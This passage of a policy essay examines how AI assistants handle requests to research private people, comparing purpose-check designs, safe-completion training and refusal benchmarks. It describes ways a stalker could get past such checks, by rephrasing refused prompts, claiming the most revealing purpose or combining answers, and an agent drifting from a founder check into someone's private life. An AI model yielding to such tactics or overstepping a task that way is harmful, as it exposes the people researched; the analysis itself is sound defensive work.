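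The second premise is true of many home addresses. An assistant that refuses to give one may still tell the user where else to look. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, found that Gemini and ChatGPT did this. A user can also try a different assistant. Sherman cites a test by the technology blog Futurism in which Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures.

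But a listing is useful only to someone who knows it is about the right person. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), 71 study participants in the United States signed up for commercial services that find a customer's records at data brokers and request their removal. The participants gave the services their full names, email addresses and cities, but only 41.1% of the records the services found were about the right person. Many of the others presumably belonged to people with the same name or date of birth.

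The sample was small and most participants were students, so the figure may not hold for everyone. Still, a stranger who knows only Anna's name would probably do worse than a service she has told where she lives. Much of an assistant's help would be comparing ages, relatives and towns until only one Anna fits.

Her whereabouts on Thursday evening are even harder to find elsewhere. No people-search site sells them, and a search engine would return the swimming timetable and the café review only to someone who thought to look for them. The second premise therefore holds for a listed address, is doubtful for a correct identification, and mostly fails for conclusions that nobody has published.

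Sherman makes a similar comparison between public records on paper and those sold by data brokers. The paper records take much more work to obtain. To get an address from a filing cabinet, a stalker has to know roughly where the victim lives, go there in person and perhaps wait. To buy it from a broker, he needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age.

### When Norwegians could see who was looking

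Adding a small obstacle would achieve little if it merely sent people elsewhere. Norway's tax records, which show what every taxpayer earns, owns and pays, are a test case. They went online in 2001, and according to the BBC's *Norway* (2017), looking people up became "pure entertainment for many." Since 2014, people have been able to see who has looked them up.

The records stayed public, but searches fell from 16.5 million in the year before the restrictions to around two million a year. They were still low in 2022, at 1.3 million, according to a later update to The Local's *Norway's tax list* (2020). The head of the tax authority told the BBC that tips about tax evasion hadn't fallen, so the change doesn't seem to have discouraged people who wanted to report cheating.

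NewsinEnglish.no's *Tax lists released, snooping reduced* reports that people could keep their names out of the log by paying a firm 100 to 200 kroner, then about $12 to $24, to search on their behalf. It doesn't say how many did. A man looking for a woman who had fled from him would have more reason to pay than someone curious about a neighbor's salary.

Snooping fell sharply in Norway, but it may still have accounted for most of the remaining searches. Statistics Norway's *Public disclosure of tax information* (2022) examined about one million searches from 2014 and 2015 and concluded that people made most of them to compare themselves with others. About a quarter were within households or workplaces that the researchers could identify.

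Norway didn't ask anyone for a reason either. It identified the people searching and told the subject about them, so its experience is only indirect evidence about asking. Telling the subject can also put the searcher at risk. Skatteetaten's *Search the tax lists*, the tax authority's guide, says that a subject can see the searcher's name, year of birth and postal area. If Anna lived in Norway and looked up her former partner, he could learn which area she had moved to. The guide also sets a limit of 500 people a month, which would not stop a stalker with one target.

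Criminologists have studied the same question for longer, by checking whether crime moves when better locks or lighting make it harder in one place. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures and found that displacement was the exception. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction. Crime also fell in places that the measures didn't cover about as often as it moved elsewhere.

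These findings probably apply better to an impulsive user than to a determined one. A thief who can't open one car can take another or go home, but Anna's former partner is looking only for Anna, so he has to find her another way.

### Removing the other sources

The second premise also depends on the other sources staying available. Getting removed from people-search sites has long been slow. Consumer Reports found that when people asked the sites to remove their listings, 70% were gone within a week, compared with 0% to 58.7% for paid removal services. In a study by He and colleagues, participants had 48.2% of their records removed on average, though some of those records were about other people.

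Privacy law made little visible difference at first. The Record reports that half of the 32 volunteers in the Consumer Reports test were in California, which has strict privacy laws, and half were in New York, which had none. The New Yorkers did slightly better, though with so few people this may be chance.

California's Delete Act was meant to make removal easier. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their information, through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Brokers had to start processing the requests on August 1. The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, says over 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. Of those, 99% had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more.

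Those figures measure deletions and can't show whether fewer stalkers found their victims. There are also several gaps in the system:

- *Public records:* Brokers don't have to delete information that is publicly available, such as information from a public record.
- *Unregistered brokers:* He and colleagues found that 71.7% of the brokers covered by removal services weren't on a government register. They collected this data in 2024, before DROP opened.
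- *Delays:* Brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days, so a listing can stay on sale for weeks. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a new law that shortens this to 30 days.
- *Audits:* Independent audits of brokers don't start until January 2028. National Law Review's *SPEAK NOW OR FOREVER HOLD YOUR PEACE* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy proposed detailed rules for them on November 13, 2026, and will take comments until January 6, 2027.

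Some brokers demand information from people trying to opt out when they should be checking buyers. According to *California Takes Historic Action Against Data Brokers* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the agency took action against LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker that demanded sensitive information, including partial Social Security numbers, before letting Californians opt out. Sherman writes that people-search brokers rarely run any serious check on their buyers. A woman hiding from a man may therefore have to prove more about herself to a broker than he does.

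Many states also have address-confidentiality programs, which give people escaping abuse a substitute address to use on official records. This keeps the real address out of those records, so a broker or an assistant has less to find. But the programs don't cover a swimming club's results or a café review, and deleting those may not be enough. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI search tools still showed profiles, including phone numbers, after someone had deleted the original posts.

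If Anna has used these schemes, an assistant's answer matters more, because her former partner has fewer places to look. An assistant that pieced her address together from county records would undo much of her work.

### Who would find it anyway

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, helping everyone did 980 units of good and 2,000 units of harm.

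If 80% of the people the assistant refuses would find the same information elsewhere, helping everyone adds only 196 units of good and 400 of harm, because most of both would have happened anyway. The net loss shrinks from 1,020 units to 204, but it is still a loss. The investor can look elsewhere just as the former partner can, so the good and the harm shrink by the same proportion.

The balance changes only if one group depends on the assistant more than the other. In the table below, refusing everyone always scores zero, and the other numbers show how much better or worse each policy is:

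| Would find it elsewhere | Help everyone | Bare question | Verified check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1,020 | −667 | +633 |
| 80% of honest users, 80% of malicious users | −204 | −133 | +127 |
| 60% of honest users, 90% of malicious users | +192 | +183 | +313 |
| 90% of honest users, 60% of malicious users | −702 | −517 | +3 |

In the third row, 40% of honest users depend on the assistant but only 10% of malicious users do. This shifts the balance as much as reducing the harm of each misuse from 100 units to 25. Asking without verifying was worthwhile only when a misuse did at least about 29 units of harm, so here it does slightly worse than helping everyone. Someone who thinks asking is pointless needs to prove that this row describes the actual situation.

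The best reason to think the third row matches the real world is that people who mean harm may be more persistent than people with harmless reasons. Youens spent six weeks and $204 finding Amy Boyer, whereas someone looking up a Friday date may give up after one refusal.

But honest users can often ask Anna herself, an option malicious users lack. Her former partner, for example, can't ask her for her new address. If she has also removed her listings from people-search sites, the fourth row may describe him better.

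Whether asking matters also depends on which fact the user wants. Facts about Anna's company are easy to find, and her address may be easy to buy, but where she will be on Thursday evening is hard to work out without help. So the argument that the user could get the information elsewhere is weakest for the most dangerous fact.

The argument is stronger once we count the burden of the check, which takes the user's time whether or not the answer is available elsewhere. Suppose that a verified check burdens each of the 1,000 users by 0.05 units of time and annoyance, for a total of 50 units. If 80% of both groups would find the information elsewhere, checking is still 77 units better than refusing everyone. If 95% would, it is 18 units worse. With these numbers, helping everyone would be worse still, at a loss of 51 units, so the best policy would be to refuse without asking.

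### When somebody else would have helped him

The discussion so far has been only about consequences. Suppose Anna's former partner could buy her address elsewhere in ten minutes, but he asks the assistant for it and says he wants to hurt her. Giving it to him still seems wrong, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if the robbers had a second driver waiting.

According to the argument from complicity, contributing to a wrong can be wrong even if someone else would have made the same contribution. Accepting this also guards against a situation in which every AI company helps because its competitors would, the information becomes available everywhere, and each company cites the others as its excuse.

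The best reply is that contributing to harm doesn't by itself make anyone complicit. The swimming club helped the former partner by publishing its timetable, but nobody would call it his accomplice, because it knew nothing about him. An assistant is usually in much the same position, since most people who look someone up mean no harm. If the company refused them all to avoid complicity, the person with the date would lose out, and Anna might be no safer.

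That reply works as an argument against refusing everyone, but it makes purpose more important, because the club differs from an accomplice in what it knows. A company can't avoid responsibility by designing its assistant to ignore what users reveal. This supports OpenAI's rule of refusing a user who reveals a bad purpose, even when he could find the answer with one search.

When a user shows no sign of bad intent, the risk of complicity adds little to the calculation above. That risk doesn't require the assistant to question every user. Asking also wouldn't clear a company of complicity if it ignored signs that the answers were false, as ChoicePoint did.

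## Ways to build a purpose check into an assistant

Refusing users who reveal a bad purpose helps, but most users don't reveal one. For everyone else, an AI company has to decide when its assistant should ask about purpose, what users must provide, and how their answers change the help they get.

### Six designs

These are simplified designs, and a real assistant could combine several of them.

| Design | What triggers it | What the user supplies | What the assistant releases | What the company records | How it fails |
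|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed limits* | A request for a forbidden fact, such as a private person's home address | Nothing extra | Everything outside the limits | Nothing extra | Permitted facts combine into a dangerous one |
| *Always ask* | Any person-research request | A reason | A full compilation, if the reason sounds plausible | The reason, as part of the conversation | Liars learn what to say |
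| *Ask when sensitive* | A private subject and sensitive information | A reason | Ordinary facts at once, sensitive ones after a plausible reason | Reasons for sensitive requests | The request looks harmless, or the lie sounds good |
| *Certification* | Any research on a private person | A name and a signed statement of purpose | A full compilation | Who asked, about whom, why, and what they received | Nobody reads the records, or the liar doesn't fear them |
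| *Verified professionals* | A request for more than basic facts | Proof of a profession | Basic facts for everyone, more for professionals | The proof and the searches | People without credentials lose out, and some professionals lie |
| *Purpose-limited answers* | Any person-research request | What the user needs to find out | Only facts that serve that need | Nothing extra | Users collect answers to several purposes |

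Fixed limits are easy to explain and don't require anyone to give up privacy. But even a ban on revealing where a private person regularly spends time won't protect Anna unless the model detects that the swimming timetable reveals where she will be on Thursday evening.

An assistant that always asks for a purpose would question even someone who wants to know how a senator voted. Even honest users would soon type whatever got them past the question.

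Asking only about sensitive requests avoids most of that annoyance. But an assistant often can't tell whether a subject is a private person until it has looked her up, and the request "find out everything about Anna" doesn't show that the results will include her routine. The assistant would need to check when the request arrives and again when it sees the results. Anna is also a borderline case, because she is the public face of her company but otherwise a private person.

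Certification comes from the FCRA, which punishes people who obtain reports under false pretenses. An AI company would have to rely mostly on its terms of service instead.

Verified access has the same problem as Europe's company registers, since someone must decide who qualifies. A credential also proves what a person's job is but doesn't show why he is looking someone up, and the police officers who tracked women with license-plate cameras had valid credentials.

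With purpose-limited answers, the assistant asks "What do you need to find out?" rather than "Why do you want to know?" A reporter can reply that she wants to know whether Anna owns a certain supplier, without mentioning the bookkeeper who tipped her off.

### Four requests about Anna

Suppose the reporter wants to trace Anna's companies and property and ask her for comment, the investor wants to check her record as a founder, and a third person has a first date with her on Friday. Her former partner also asks about her, claiming to be the person with the date.

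| Design | Reporter | Investor | First date | Former partner posing as the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Company roles and complaints, but no home address | Business history | Anna's identity and perhaps her hobbies | The same, which may lead him to the pool |
| Always ask | Everything, if she gives a reason | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Ask when sensitive | Company facts at once, property records after a reason | Business history at once | Identity at once, more after a reason | The same, including her address if his reason is good enough |
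| Certification | Everything, but her investigation is now on record | Everything | Everything, unless the form puts them off | Everything, but his name is on record |
| Verified professionals | Everything if she has a press card, basic facts if she blogs | Everything if his firm qualifies | Basic facts | Basic facts |
| Purpose-limited answers | Ownership, complaints and a business contact | Business history and lawsuits | Whether Anna is who she claims to be, and any record of violence | The same, most of which he knows |

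Anna's date and her former partner get the same answer under every design because they give the same reason. Certification matters only later, when the police might find the former partner's name in the records. The most important thing to compare across designs is therefore what that answer contains.

An assistant that always asks for a purpose, or has the user certify one, would include Anna's routine in its answer. Verified access would leave it out, but might also deny her date a check for violence, depending on what the company considers a basic fact. With purpose-limited answers, her date gets that check and her former partner learns little he can use.

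The designs differ most in how they treat the reporter because some of the information she needs is dangerous. A property search might show that Anna owns her supplier's warehouse, but it might also show where Anna lives. An assistant with purpose-limited answers can confirm that Anna owns the warehouse without revealing where she lives. Certification would give the reporter both facts, but it would also create a record that could expose her story.

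The investor does about equally well under all the designs. Most of the information he needs is public and he has little to hide, so the stricter designs mainly slow him down.

The table makes purpose-limited answers look safer than they are, because it assumes that the former partner will claim to be a date when he could claim any purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer for a date would let him do 5 units of harm, the answer for an investor 20, and the answer for a reporter 40. He would then say he is a reporter. However careful the answer for dates is, Anna's safety depends on the most revealing answer that a stranger can get without proof. He could also ask three times, claiming a different purpose each time, and combine the answers.

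An assistant that limits its answers to the user's stated purpose therefore also needs fixed rules, so that it never gives out Anna's address or routine based on a purpose it hasn't verified. Within those rules, limiting answers to the stated purpose mainly helps when the user is telling the truth. For example, an honest date who becomes obsessed with Anna months later won't have an old compilation that mentions the pool.

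Shorter answers also contain fewer mistakes. The best system that Chen and colleagues tested was 93% accurate. At that rate, an answer with five facts would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent.

### Training a model to limit its answers

OpenAI has trained its models to do something similar with dangerous subjects. Its older models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this goes wrong. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a request for technical details about igniting fireworks material when it read like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded more sinister.

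Their alternative is to judge the answer instead of the user. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward *r* is

*r = h × s*

Here is how that could work when someone has a date with Anna and asks for everything about her, again with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full profile, including Thursday evenings | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
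| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Confirmation of her name, photograph and job | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The scores are multiplied, so a response that scores zero for safety scores zero overall, however helpful it is. The model can also get credit for helpfulness by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. It doesn't have to work out whether the user is lying, although OpenAI still wants it to refuse anyone who states a clear intent to do harm.

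The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. The new method again made answers to ambiguous prompts safer, but had little effect on the safety of answers to other prompts.

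Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

Some of the 9,000 prompts concerned other people's private information, including attempts to locate it, and Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 was safer than o3 in that category too. But the category covers sensitive information generally, so its score doesn't show how well the model handles requests to research a person. The human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behavior, and OpenAI graded most of the answers with its own model, according to its own policies.

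An independent benchmark, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), gives less favorable results. It tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. A model passes a set only if it answers all three versions safely.

Privacy was one of the two weakest of the seven subject areas on this measure. Models were too generous with privacy requests, and they also gave relatively little safe help when the requests were ambiguous.

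The most practical finding concerns how models answer ambiguous requests:

| How the model answered | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| In general terms, on the topic requested | 22% | 58% |
| Concretely, after turning the request into a safer task | 54% | 19% |
| Directly | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, perhaps because a vague answer can still help someone find a person. If the assistant says that Anna "swims regularly at a pool in town" without giving a time and place, her former partner can look up the rest. The assistant could instead turn the request into a safer task by helping the user confirm a date's identity and plan a first meeting, neither of which requires information about her swimming. However, the models chose how to answer each prompt, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

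In about a quarter of the sets of ambiguous prompts, some wordings got safe answers and others didn't, so if Anna's former partner fails on the first attempt, rephrasing the request may work.

Uppaal and colleagues count tracking and identifying people as privacy harms, which comes close to person research. But the tested models answered single text messages and didn't search for anyone, and language models wrote the prompts. A language model also graded the answers. It rated the harm in answers to ambiguous prompts 0.71 points lower than human annotators did, on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true share of unsafe answers may be higher than reported.

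### What users get when they explain themselves

Several of the six designs release more information to people who give a good reason. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how giving such a reason affects a model's answers. They simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models, using 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram for a marketing class. For each request, a checklist of about 18 items listed what an innocent user would need to know.

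When the user gave no explanation, the models supplied between 11% and 38% of the items, depending on the model. When the user explained the innocent purpose during the conversation, they supplied between 37% and 75%. So explaining does help honest people. Campbell and colleagues found the opposite among students defending computer networks, which suggests the effect depends heavily on the kind of request.

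The explanations also led to more harmful answers. The share of conversations with at least one harmful answer rose from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4% to 22% for GPT-5.4, and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The extra turns probably caused part of the increase, since answers became somewhat more harmful even when users explained nothing.

All the simulated users were honest, but a liar could type the same words. The figures therefore give some idea of what a company risks when stating a purpose can get a user a fuller answer. They are of little use for judging person research in particular, because the main results combine all kinds of requests.

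Users who explained their purpose without repeating the request got less harmful answers than those who asked again with the purpose added, and about as much useful information. Users who argued with the refusal got less useful information than average. An assistant that declines part of a request should therefore probably invite the user to say what they need, which it also has to know to limit an answer to the user's purpose.

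How people feel about a partial answer matters too, since an annoyed user may go to a less careful assistant. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to judge chatbot replies while playing people with innocent or malicious motives. Each person saw eight replies. The table shows how far the ratings fell below those for a full answer, on a seven-point scale:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency |
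|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 |

The type of reply affected the ratings a great deal, while the user's motive made almost no difference. This favors designs that give every user at least a partial answer, which the nine models tested in the study seldom did by default.

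But the partial answers in the experiment were vague on purpose and included no notice that anything had been left out. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. This is worrying because someone vetting a date might mistake a short, friendly answer for a complete background check.

An assistant should therefore say when it has limited its answer. It can say that it doesn't give out addresses or routines, but it shouldn't say that it found Anna's routine and is withholding it, because her former partner would then know that the routine can be found. The experiment didn't test partial answers that include such a disclosure. Users would probably like them less than vague partial answers, but more than a refusal.

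None of the requests in the experiment named a person. The closest were general questions, such as how to check someone's academic achievements or gather someone's family history.

### Identity documents and who lacks them

Certification and verified access both depend on knowing who the user is, and AI companies have begun to check. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity from July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes "identity and business verification for a few use cases" to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Those reasons could cover someone who keeps researching private people, but none is specific to that kind of research.

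The company uses an outside firm, Persona. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, users may have to supply a live selfie and a passport, driver's license or national identity card. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) calls the change part of the policy's most substantive revision since September 2025.

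If the company links each account to one verified person, a banned user can't open another, so losing access becomes a more serious penalty for lying. Checking a user's passport still doesn't reveal why they are interested in Anna.

Anthropic's identity check can't support a system of access for professionals, because it doesn't accept employee badges or student IDs. Excluding them makes sense for proving identity, but reporters and compliance officers show their profession with press cards and employee badges. A company that wanted to verify professions would have to examine many kinds of credentials from many countries and decide what to do about people who have none.

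Requiring official documents also excludes some people who have good reasons to ask. A woman who wants to check her partner's past may be unable to show her passport because he keeps it. In the Clare's Law process, a social worker can vouch for an applicant who has no documents. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company can't make exceptions when it asks for documents. Refusing exceptions may be reasonable for protecting accounts, but it would be a bad rule for a safety check.

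Companies can verify some things without seeing the documents. For age checks, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company receives only a pass or a fail. A press association could similarly confirm that a user is a member without giving the AI company her name. But if she misused her access, the AI company would know less about her, and the police would have to ask the association for her name.

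### Records of who researched whom

Every design leaves some record, since the company usually has the conversation. Certification adds a searchable list of who researched whom and why. That list would be valuable to a stalker, a divorce lawyer or a company that wants to know which reporters are investigating it.

The entries would also contain accusations. If someone says they are checking Anna because a friend called her violent, the company holds an unproven claim about her that she has never seen.

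A company can reduce the danger by recording only the date, the subject and a broad category of purpose, and by deleting old entries. But an auditor needs old, specific entries to catch people who lie about their purpose.

Deleting entries quickly could conflict with a company's other uses of the same conversations. Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they let it use their chats to improve Claude. Unless the company treats research on people differently, a user who agreed to this might leave a five-year record of having investigated a violent partner.

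One advantage of a list organized by subject is that Anna could inspect and correct it. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its services, but Anna wouldn't think to read it unless she suspected that someone had researched her.

The company could instead notify Anna that someone had looked her up, but it would first have to work out which Anna the user meant and find her contact details, which is the research the check exists to limit. It would also have to avoid notifying the wrong Anna, or alerting a dishonest director to a reporter's research.

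Correcting mistakes is hard for a similar reason. If Anna reports that the bankruptcy belongs to another woman, the company must store the correction, confirm that she is the right Anna, and make sure that later answers use it. A simpler protection is for the assistant to cite its source for every serious claim and say when it isn't sure the record is about the right person, though this doesn't help Anna if the reader ignores the warning.

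### Agents that keep searching

Some assistants now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own rather than just answering a question. An agent might ask about purpose at the start and then search for hours.

Suppose the investor tells an agent to check Anna's record as a founder:

1. The agent finds her current company and an earlier one that failed.
2. It finds a lawsuit over the failure, and the court papers give her old address.
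3. It searches for the address to confirm that this is the right Anna, and finds a relative who lived there.
4. The relative's social media posts mention Anna's swimming.

Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but by the fourth the agent is looking into Anna's private life rather than checking a founder. The investor never lied, and nobody decided to make that change.

The agent could turn his purpose into a list of questions at the start, such as which companies Anna has run and who has sued her, and stop when it has answered them. It would ask him again only if it needed something different in kind, such as a new subject, a home address or a private account. This resembles the rule in *Maracich* that each use of the drivers' records needed its own justification. Asking him at every step wouldn't help much, because he would soon approve everything without reading it.

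The limits also have to cover what the agent collects, not just its final report. An agent may keep notes as it works and save them to other services the user has connected. If the notes mention the café, leaving it out of the report doesn't protect the person being researched. When several agents share the work, one might find the timetable and another the review, so something has to examine their combined notes.

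An agent can also keep watching a person after the task is done. If someone asks it to report anything new about Anna before Friday's date, the task should expire on Friday. The former partner, who wants to monitor her indefinitely, would then have to invent a new reason every week, and an auditor could look for that pattern.

None of the experiments on adjusting answers tested an agent on a task like this. A model that keeps a single answer within limits might still exceed them over hundreds of searches.

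### When a business supplies the purpose

Many people use an assistant through another company's product. That company, known as the operator, can write standing instructions for the model. For example, a firm that sells software to banks might tell the model that every user is a compliance officer screening customers against sanctions lists.

If the operator states the purpose once for all searches, an honest compliance officer doesn't have to explain each one or reveal that the bank suspects someone. But that one sentence then covers thousands of searches, and the model can't tell which of them is an employee looking up his ex-wife.

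The operator often knows why a user is researching someone. A bank, for example, knows which customers each officer is reviewing, so its software could attach a case number to every request and block searches about anyone else. The AI company wouldn't need to see the details of the case.

It does have to make sure that operators carry out such checks. Anthropic's July changes apply to its Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to its Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform. Someone with a personal subscription may therefore face an identity check, while someone using another company's people-finding product may face only whatever check that company has built.

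An AI company has more power over operators than over individual users. It can require them to certify their purposes, keep records and accept audits, and it can cut them off if they don't. After the ChoicePoint case, an obvious warning sign is a bank that runs more searches than it has customers. A limit that operators can't switch off, like OpenAI's, also protects Anna from an operator that doesn't check anything.

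A dating app could check its own records to see whether Anna has matched with a user, which a general assistant can't do, so a stranger couldn't simply claim to have a date with her. The evidence would come from something she did, as it does for many of the purposes in the FCRA. The app also has her contact details, so it could ask her permission for a check and tell her when one takes place.

Anna's former partner could still create a fake profile, match with her and request the check. But he would have to convince Anna first, and she would know that somebody had asked. If the app then confirmed only her name, photograph and job, without naming her company, he would learn little he didn't already know.
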